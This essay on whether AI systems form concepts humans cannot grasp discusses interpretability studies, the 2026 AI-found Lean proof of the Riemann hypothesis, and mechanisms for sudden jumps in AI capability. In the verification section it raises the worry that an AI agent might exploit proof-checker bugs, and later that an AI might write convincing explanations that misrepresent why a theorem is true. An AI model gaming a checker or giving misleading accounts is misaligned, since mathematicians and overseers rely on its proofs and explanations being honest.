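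*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while noting that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. The safest conclusion is that capable models often treat the same things as similar. They could still form many unfamiliar concepts, because two systems can both place beagles near terriers even if only one of them represents some other feature of dogs.

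Evidence from chess is mixed on whether AI systems form concepts that people lack. AlphaZero could not have copied its concepts from people, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that simple calculations on its activations could recover many human chess concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, and they describe the deeper representations as alien. The lower accuracy shows that human concepts are harder to detect in the deeper layers, but not that concepts unknown to people have replaced them.

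### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, a model's concept of a good answer may overlap with a person's without being the same. They argue that people should create new words for machine concepts, partly because a familiar word makes it easy to mistake the machine's concept for the human one.

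They tested this on Gemma, a language model from Google. Such models store each word in their vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers. They wanted the word to describe answers that Gemma scores highly, so they had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained the word so that using it in a request made high-scoring answers more likely. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave the answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good.

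That difference is small, and the word's meaning was not very alien. The "good" recipe was effusive and used rich language, and the lowest-scoring answers were often refusals.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue that larger models will not automatically come to share human concepts. They point out that a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's answer. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, and Move 37 is one of their examples.

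Advocates of inventing words for machine concepts accept that existing words might be able to describe any such concept, but argue that the descriptions could be too long to be useful. Someone who had no word for "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not easily form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for inventing words. It also means the difficulty is a resource limit, since a long description is inconvenient but not impossible to understand.

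Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues followed up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) by training a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had taught Gemini the new word.

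They call "lack" a machine-only synonym for "brevity". No English speaker would have guessed this use of the word, but anyone can understand it after reading a few of the answers. People already had the idea of brevity, and only its connection to the word "lack" was new to them.

### Features without a human name

Researchers can also look for concepts without deciding in advance what to look for. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns thousands of "features" and rebuilds a model's activations from a few of them at a time. If a feature is active only on parts of proteins that bind zinc, for instance, researchers can label it "zinc binding". Many features in models of biology have no such label.

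*RumiFold* (November 2026) describes a language model trained to predict how proteins fold. The paper compared the features in one version of the model with thousands of annotations in a protein database, and only 13.7% of the features matched. It calls this a lower bound because the database is incomplete. A feature may also have no match because it combines several known properties, or because it is an artefact of the autoencoder used to extract the features.

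*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells and found that 41–55% of their features had no annotation. Nearly all of these were grouped with annotated features that tended to be active at the same time. The groups were so broad that almost any feature would have shared one with an annotated feature, so this is weak evidence that the unannotated features concern familiar biology. Only 1.4–4.7% of the unannotated features were isolated, and the researchers did not test the effects of altering them.

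The number of unnamed features also depends on who does the naming. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that AI agents based on GPT-5 wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features in another protein model, though these descriptions may not be accurate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses similar work on language models, in which a second model labels each feature from samples of text that activate it, and notes that some features are still hard to interpret.

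A puzzling model can turn out to rely on something simple. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers expected it to rely mainly on chemical marks on the DNA, but nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the fragments.

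The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it would assign the higher risk score to the person with Alzheimer's about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test included only 25 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 95%. If the finding holds up, the model found a link that researchers had not explored, but it did so using a familiar concept, length.

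### New, hard or impossible

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates discovering an idea from learning it. The 1,155 participants collected points by making ten moves through a network of links. Participants who always avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy, accepting three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400, could earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

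Each group of participants had five "generations", each of which could learn from the one before. In the groups without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy. A simple learning program found it in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. In 15 other groups, three copies of such a program took part in the first generation only. People in all 15 groups learned the strategy from them, and in 9 groups it survived to the last generation. Many participants could explain it in writing.

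The strategy was very hard for people to discover in the few minutes they had, but fairly easy to learn. The grandmasters' scores suggest the same pattern on a smaller scale, and it may also explain what happened in Go. The evidence that machines find ideas new to people is therefore strong. It supports a modest form of the second step of the five-step argument, that machines need not share the habits that keep people from finding certain ideas.

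There is also some evidence that people find certain ideas hard to learn. In pilots of the same experiment, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lessons, although they had limited time to study and could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their own moves. These difficulties look like resource limits, which more practice, better teaching or written notes might ease.

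None of the experiments found a concept that people cannot learn. To look for one, researchers would need a good test of whether someone has learned a concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test in which a person studies examples of a machine concept, discusses them with the model, and then predicts whether the concept applies to new cases. If people kept failing this test while other machines passed it easily, that would be some evidence that people cannot learn the concept.

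Researchers would also have to answer Davidson's objection by showing that the concept was real, since an unlabelled feature might be noise. The best candidates would be features that people could not learn to predict, but whose removal made the machine much worse at a task whose results people could check.

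## Do the AI proofs of 2026 go beyond what humans can understand?

Mathematics tests human understanding more clearly than chess programs or protein models do, because a proof checker can confirm an argument that no person follows. People then know that the proof is correct and that they are missing something. AI systems produced many proofs in 2026, and the most famous, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is very hard to read.

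### What the Riemann hypothesis is

The hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

The sum has a finite value only for some s, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would put them on a line in the plane of complex numbers.

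The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers thin out. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to x. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is smaller than

√x · ln x / 8π

For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out much larger errors at higher numbers. A generalised version covers related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

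On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of both versions, which he had found with the company's language model Claude. He released no paper with it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

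Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on the hypothesis eventually. His work on it with Claude took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. By his account, he had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he steered the project towards a setting where they might also work for the primes. Claude then did much of the technical work, in an area of number theory that Alpöge admits he has not mastered. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

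His main example of Claude's contribution goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who found a simple proof of a related hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree d that is zero m times over at every solution, just as (x − 3)<sup>2</sup> is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. The equation therefore has at most d/m solutions, and a larger m gives a tighter limit.

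Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a zero repeated m times. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, which they can't do to a single number such as 7. Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to x, the chain would have about √x links, or about a million when x is a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

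Nearly all the evidence about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. But his method seems to have differed from the one behind the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who found that Alpöge had repeatedly used his expertise to guide Claude, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

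### How people know that it is correct

A Lean file can mislead people without containing any error of logic. Its author might define the zeta function slightly wrongly, for instance, and so prove a true theorem that is not the Riemann hypothesis. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

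1. Is the formal statement right? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.

2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly.

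4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers accepted it, including some that outside programmers had written in other programming languages.

The last question became more pressing during 2026 because AI models were finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He had never seen an agent try this unprompted, but he created a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that another checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to go through the whole export.

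So people confirmed in about a day that the proof is correct, without understanding it. Most AI mathematics has had less scrutiny. According to Xena, only about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with any Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### What experts had understood by early December

People worked out the proof's overall structure within days. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and traces nearly all the difficulty to one estimate. The estimate concerns a sum over the primes up to x, adjusted so that its expected value is about zero. The proof shows that there are stretches of the number line, arbitrarily far out, where this sum never rises above roughly √x. Each stretch runs from some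 number Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>, so one starting at 100 million would end at a trillion.

The remaining steps use methods that number theorists know well. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum above that level somewhere in one of the stretches, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so none has a real part less than 1/2 either.

Explaining why the estimate holds is much harder. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. McBurnett mentions two shorter accounts. One is a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who lists the steps he still takes on trust. The other is a later 45-page outline by Rubinstein.

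The number theorist Filippo Nuccio found that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Terence Tao's preliminary view was that it appears to use the full power of several modern theories. In late November, Buzzard told a reporter, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. They had had the code for only eleven days, and experts often need months to check an important proof even when its human author is available to answer questions.

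### The human proof released on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also set out to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, described the draft as "all human, with no AI". His colleague Brian Conrad had studied it for months, and so far it was "looking good". The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the writing before any announcement.

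The draft does not prove the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that are false as printed. Some of these may be easy to repair. More seriously, the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis, so assuming that step means assuming the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready. Conrad has said that it needs major revisions before anyone can judge whether the approach will succeed.

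Masullo wrote his argument for human readers, and a leading expert read it carefully and was encouraged, but that did not make it correct. Likewise, the fact that Alpöge's proof is unreadable is not evidence against it.

### Proofs that people could absorb

Some of the other AI results of 2026 were much easier to take in. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, such as

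(x, y, z) → (x + y<sup>2</sup>, y, z)

The Jacobian determinant measures, roughly, how much such a rule stretches space near each point. For this rule it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the rule. Here, (x, y, z) → (x − y<sup>2</sup>, y, z) undoes it.

To check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a person only has to calculate its determinant and find two different points that the rule sends to the same place, which shows that the rule can't be undone. In a July 2026 post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Mathematicians had failed to find it for decades, but they could understand it as soon as they saw it.

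The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a closer comparison. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis requires only that the real parts of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1, not that they equal 1/2. OpenAI released an AI proof of it on 6 October. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the argument. The proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts, though many experts had expected it to require new ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

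Dunn had an advantage because the proof relies partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered. A proof is much easier to understand when the people who know its main tools are still working on them. The proof also mattered because, in Radziwiłł's judgment, the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

A third AI proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, does seem to contain something new. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is easy to tell whether all the clues can hold at once, by trying each value for one unknown and following the clues to the others. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, to tell puzzles in which nearly all the clues can hold at once from those in which hardly any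 can. OpenAI released its proof in October with a formal version in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

Moshkovitz must have followed the construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture well enough to see that it was new, so a new idea doesn't have to be unreadable. The Riemann proof seems to consist largely of tools that specialists already use, but nobody can yet follow it as a whole.

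### How much of the difficulty is length?

A person who spent ten seconds on each line and read for eight hours every day would need about 16 years to finish all 17 million lines, and ten seconds is hardly enough for a difficult line. The checker that Sutherland timed took less than half an hour.

Alpöge had also produced a written version, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted a few days later that this number was a "joke", and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he had made it long on purpose because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and that he would bet most of it was unnecessary.

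He was soon proved right about the code. On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau, working with others at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition is about 76,000 lines long, according to Rubinstein, or roughly 1/220 the length of the original. It passed the same kinds of checks as the original. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, someone could read it in 26 days. A more readable edition of about 300,000 lines would take 104 days.

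Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by using automatic tools to delete code that the final theorems never used, but could remove only about 8%. Most of the length came from necessary steps done wastefully, so someone had to rewrite the proof from scratch. Jay also reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. A human author would have cited a textbook for many of these.

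Nobody knows how long a proper paper would be. Jay scales the 250,000 pages down in proportion to the code and gets just under 1,300. With the corrected figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because the compact edition fits more mathematics into each line, but both lengths are normal for a long human proof.

Human mathematicians have handled much longer proofs. The classification of the finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, takes up well over 10,000 journal pages. Many people wrote it over several decades, and most mathematicians who use the theorem have read only a small part of the proof. A group can handle a longer proof than a single reader can, because each member can master one part and write short summaries for the others. Alpöge's 60,000 pages would be about six times as long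 as the classification, but the shortened versions would be much shorter than the classification. No individual could read the original because of its length, which is a resource limit that other mathematicians and AI systems have already eased.

### How much is bad writing?

The original code was also badly written for human readers. Jay reports that only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments. Alpöge himself made fun of the written version, whose first theorem began by noting that a number not equal to 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2.

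Tao has noticed this habit in AI writing more generally. According to McBurnett, he calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. Proof checkers don't correct the habit, since they require every trivial step, don't reward a good overview, and accept a roundabout proof as readily as a direct one. Training an AI only to pass the checker therefore gives it no incentive to learn to explain its proofs.

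Better writing has already helped, without any change in what human minds can do. Sernau's readable edition comes with documentation and a reading guide, and Naskręcki's map links each component to the relevant code.

### How widely the proof ranges

A proof can also be hard because it uses more fields than any one person knows. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this by comparing five proofs that exist in Lean. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came from work with AI. The other three are human proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

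With Claude's help, Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited mathematics papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it, and used these fields to calculate two measures for each proof. The first is the effective number of fields, which would be 10 for a proof with its steps spread evenly over ten fields and far lower for a proof with nine-tenths of its steps in one field. The second is the share of links that join two different fields, where a link means that one step uses another.

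The Riemann proof ranked highest on both measures. It spans 12 fields, and 29% of its links are between fields. Zador thinks this largely supports what mathematicians had told him, that proofs found with AI span more of mathematics than human proofs do.

The evidence is thin, though. Zador points out that he is not a mathematician, that he relied on automatic analysis, and that he assigned the steps of the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs more roughly than the others. Two AI proofs are also too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the problem. The Riemann hypothesis may need more fields than Carleson's theorem whether a human or an AI proves it. The original code also had to include theories missing from Lean's library, and it probably contains some unnecessary steps. Both could raise its scores, so repeating the analysis on Sernau's shorter version would be a useful check.

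Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through more moves than a person could. The comparison is fair when it comes to breadth, because an AI trained on the literature of every field can look for connections across all of them. But it is misleading if taken to mean that Claude searched blindly, since blind search could never reach a proof this long. Claude and Alpöge both needed good guesses about where to look.

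If the proof is hard to understand mainly because it draws on a dozen fields, a team of specialists in those fields should eventually be able to understand it, unless the reason it works can't be summarized briefly enough for one person to take in.

### Does the proof contain ideas that people cannot grasp?

So far, nobody has pointed to an idea in the proof that mathematicians could never learn. Such an idea would be evidence of a conceptual limit. Theta lifts, Galois representations and the other tools in Naskręcki's map all come from existing research. Rubinstein stated his thirteen unproved hypotheses in classical terms, which would have been difficult if they depended on alien concepts. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof required no new kind of mathematics.

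Lean itself also limits how strange a proof can be. Anyone can look up exactly what each object in the proof is, because every term in a Lean file has a definition that traces back through other definitions to a few basic notions. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. But looking up an object is less than understanding it, because a precise definition might still leave every reader with no idea why anyone would want it.

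That possibility deserves some weight, because experts have had only about two weeks and much of the proof remains unexamined. But the available evidence favours more ordinary explanations. Other people and AI systems removed more than 99% of the proof's length within five days. They also added the missing comments and translated some of the argument into familiar language. This work would presumably have been much harder if the proof relied on an idea humans cannot understand, and so far it has gone quickly. However, Claude did much of the shortening, so the shorter proof shows that the argument can be compressed but not that people have understood it.

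Alpöge gives another reason to expect a simpler version. He thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the problem, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment", as McBurnett quotes him. On his view, people could learn the missing concepts once somebody found them. Algebra has an example of this kind of simplification. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini needed 500 pages for a nearly complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree, and other mathematicians mostly ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof.

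The Riemann proof therefore supports the weaker form of the five-step argument's first step, which requires only that human thinking has resource limits. Without AI, people had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. Alpöge and Claude proved it in about six weeks, apparently by combining more existing mathematics than any person could hold in mind.

### Is a proof that nobody understands still knowledge?

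In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI's proof lacks what makes proofs valuable. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the main ideas that make it true, and mathematicians could share those ideas and use them in other work. A proof also let readers, in principle, check the steps themselves instead of taking anyone's word that the theorem was true. A formal proof can pass a mechanical check even if nobody grasps its main ideas or could go through its steps alone.

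De Toffoli and Duede admit that human proofs are often incomplete, with unstated assumptions and small mistakes. On the usual view, such proofs are acceptable because someone could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs, so the formal proof is the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal and ask for proofs that people can understand and share.

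Their point about taking someone's word is weaker than it first appears, because anyone with a suitable computer can download the Riemann proof and run several checkers on it. That person has to trust the software and the hardware, but a mathematician who relies on the classification of finite simple groups has to trust dozens of colleagues, who are more likely to make mistakes than a well-tested checker. The important difference is that each part of the classification had at least one author who understood it, while there may be parts of the Riemann proof that no person has ever understood.

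Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even without knowing why. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without that condition. The generalised hypothesis settles further cases. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to give the right answer only if the generalised hypothesis held. To test a 300-digit number, it is enough to repeat a short calculation with each whole number from 2 to about 950,000. People can use the test without understanding Alpöge's proof. The practical gain is modest, because mathematicians found another fast test in 2002 that does not depend on the hypothesis.

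Knowing why a theorem is true is more useful for solving the next problem than knowing only that it is true, because a mathematician who knows why can often adapt the argument or see at once that it won't work elsewhere. Zador compares the situation to having a scientific theory that predicts well but is too big to fit in anyone's head. He thinks the experience of understanding comes from compression. If he is right, the length of a proof would affect understanding as well as convenience.

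Tao's position is compatible with both sides. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a public lecture given before the Riemann proof appeared, he predicted that proofs would go from scarce to abundant. He argued that mathematicians should therefore give less credit for being first and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and improving results. The last stage of digestion is canonicalization, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett quotes him as calling this "the most valuable part of the entire process".

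On this view, a machine-checked proof is a reliable starting point. Anyone simplifying the Riemann proof knows that the argument works and can have Lean check each new version. Without such a check, people may spend years trying to simplify an argument that is wrong, as Masullo's readers might have done. De Toffoli and Duede could accept all of this and still say that the triumph comes when somebody finishes digesting the proof.

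AI may do much of that work too. Claude helped shorten the proof and drafted parts of the guides to it. The mathematician Pavel Etingof, who also advises Anthropic part-time, and his co-author Slava Gerovitch imagine AI agents rewriting a vast library of machine-made mathematics so that people can read it easily. However, Lean can't check explanations the way it checks proofs. An AI system could write a clear explanation that leaves readers feeling enlightened but omits or misrepresents the real reason the theorem is true.

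Being able to do something new with an idea is a better sign of understanding it. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to similar hypotheses for whole families of number systems, although the result still depends on three published theorems. But Axiom develops AI for mathematics, so the extension is weak evidence that any person understood the method. It would be stronger evidence if a number theorist could use the central idea to prove a new result without a machine's help.

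## How could escaping human limits produce a sudden jump?

AI has helped prove theorems that people had failed to prove alone, but machines could pass human limits in one subject after another while AI as a whole improved steadily. So the fourth step of the five-step argument needs a mechanism that makes a machine's abilities grow abruptly once it passes a limit. People who expect a jump have proposed several. Most could work even if human thought had no conceptual limits, but some would be more abrupt if a machine had an idea that no person could form.

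### A missing piece

An AI system might have nearly everything it needs for independent research but lack one ability that makes the others useful, just as a petrol car without spark plugs has more than 99% of its parts but does not move.

Suppose a research project has ten stages and fails if any stage fails. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine stages and 1% of the time at the tenth will complete fewer than 1 project in 100. If its developers raise its success rate at the tenth stage to 99%, it will complete about 90 in 100.

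*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki article, distinguishes this idea from two similar ones. A "secret sauce" is a major conceptual breakthrough, whereas a missing gear can be small. A "payoff threshold" is a level of ability at which a system becomes useful for something important, such as AI research, and doesn't involve any particular piece. The article also cites the computer engineer Wei Dai's argument that small changes can matter a great deal. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same design as a typical professor's, so a few adjustments to an AI might produce a similar improvement.

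The main problem with this mechanism is that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, while an AI can work with people who do what it can't. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which takes a scientist 40 hours and a machine one hour. The scientist alone needs 400 hours. With eight stages automated, the project takes 88 hours, with nine it takes 49, and with all ten it takes 10. Automating the last stage gives the largest proportional speedup, but it is only about fivefold.

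If the tenth stage required a way of thinking that people lack too, they couldn't fill the gap, and the system would go straight from failing to succeeding. However, this could happen only with projects that nobody can complete today, and such projects usually serve some older purpose. The research group AI Impacts makes this point in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). A new ability that mattered would normally also improve some broader measure that people had already been raising by other means. A machine might design alloys using an idea no person could grasp, but engineers would still judge the alloys by their strength and price, which have been improving for centuries.

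### A threshold of generality

Game programs and language models improve through outside correction, such as human examples, game results or proof checkers. People can also invent an idea, build a second idea on it and reason with both before testing either. Some people in online debates about AI expect a sudden change once machines can do this well. A machine that could build new abstractions on its own earlier ones might keep learning in fields where nobody has prepared training data.

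Such a system would have to be very reliable. If each new idea has a 90% chance of being sound, given that the ideas it builds on are, the first mistake comes on average at about the tenth idea. At 99% it comes at about the 100th, and at 99.9% at about the 1,000th. A system whose reliability rose steadily might therefore seem to make no progress for years and then suddenly build much longer chains of sound ideas, though this would be less surprising to anyone who had been tracking its error rate.

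Humans may have already passed the only threshold of this kind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discusses a "General Intelligence Theorem" from a Greg Egan novel, which holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Deutsch holds nearly the same view. If this view is correct, a machine could become faster and have more memory, but it could not become more general than a human.

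Yudkowsky disagrees because many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and he thinks some of them never could. Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, they would not gain understanding by following a program's steps. He imagines a mind that could rewrite its own code to represent each new problem in a suitable way. If there is a real threshold of generality, he places it at that ability, well above the human level.

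But a machine cannot always tell by thinking alone whether its chain of ideas is true. It can check a proof in mathematics, but in physics two theories can both be consistent and fit all the known data, and then only an experiment can decide between them. The best reply is that existing data may contain much more than people have extracted from it, though nobody knows in how many fields this is true. For example, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that biologists had already measured, and its predictions were much better than those of methods people had designed by hand.

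Researchers already use AI to help build better AI, so learning without outside correction would cause a jump only if it were much more powerful than the feedback loops already running.

### An insight that makes training cheaper

Suppose a machine has an idea that people could not have had, and the idea cuts the computation needed to train a system of a given ability by a factor of G. The value of the idea depends on how fast training was already becoming more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it has improved by r<sup>t</sup>. Setting r<sup>t</sup> equal to G and solving for t gives

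years of progress = ln G / ln r

The best recent estimate of r comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many AI tests on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an insight that made algorithms ten times more efficient would equal about 1.3 years of progress, and one that made them a thousand times more efficient would equal about 3.9 years.

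Other values of r give quite different answers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a later estimate that efficiency triples each year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes that AI has no single accepted rate of improvement, and mentions a cost that fell 280-fold in two years.

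| Trend | Yearly factor r | Value of a tenfold insight | Value of a thousandfold insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 4.4 years | 13.3 years |
| Estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 280-fold fall in cost over two years | 16.7 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |

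The faster a field is already improving, the smaller the jump a given idea can cause. An insight that brought a thousandfold improvement would have equaled 13 years of progress at the 2010s rate, but would equal less than four years at the current rate.

These numbers measure the size of a gain, not how suddenly it arrives. Ten successive doublings also multiply to about a thousand. Spread over four years, they would roughly match the existing trend. If they came within two years on top of ordinary progress, the field would make nearly six years of progress in two, which is very fast, but people would see it happening. The gain would look like a jump only if most of it arrived in one new system.

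Algorithms spread quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers can use a better training method in their next training run, while better chips require new factories. But the first version of a new method is often worse than an old method that engineers have refined for years. By the time the new method is a thousand times better than the old one, people may have been using weaker versions of it for some time.

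An idea that people couldn't think of might cause a more sudden jump than an ordinary one. When thousands of researchers are looking for ways to save computation, somebody usually finds an ordinary idea soon after it becomes useful. An idea that none of them could think of would go unused while computers became more powerful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that if insights matter more as computing power grows, an insight found late causes a bigger jump than the same insight found early.

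Some improvements in algorithms become more valuable in this way. Suppose an old method takes n<sup>2</sup> steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n log<sub>2</sub> n steps. When n is 1,000, the old method takes about 100 times as many steps as the new one, a gap equal to 2.6 years of progress if algorithms improve sixfold a year. When n is a million, it takes about 50,000 times as many, equal to six years of progress.

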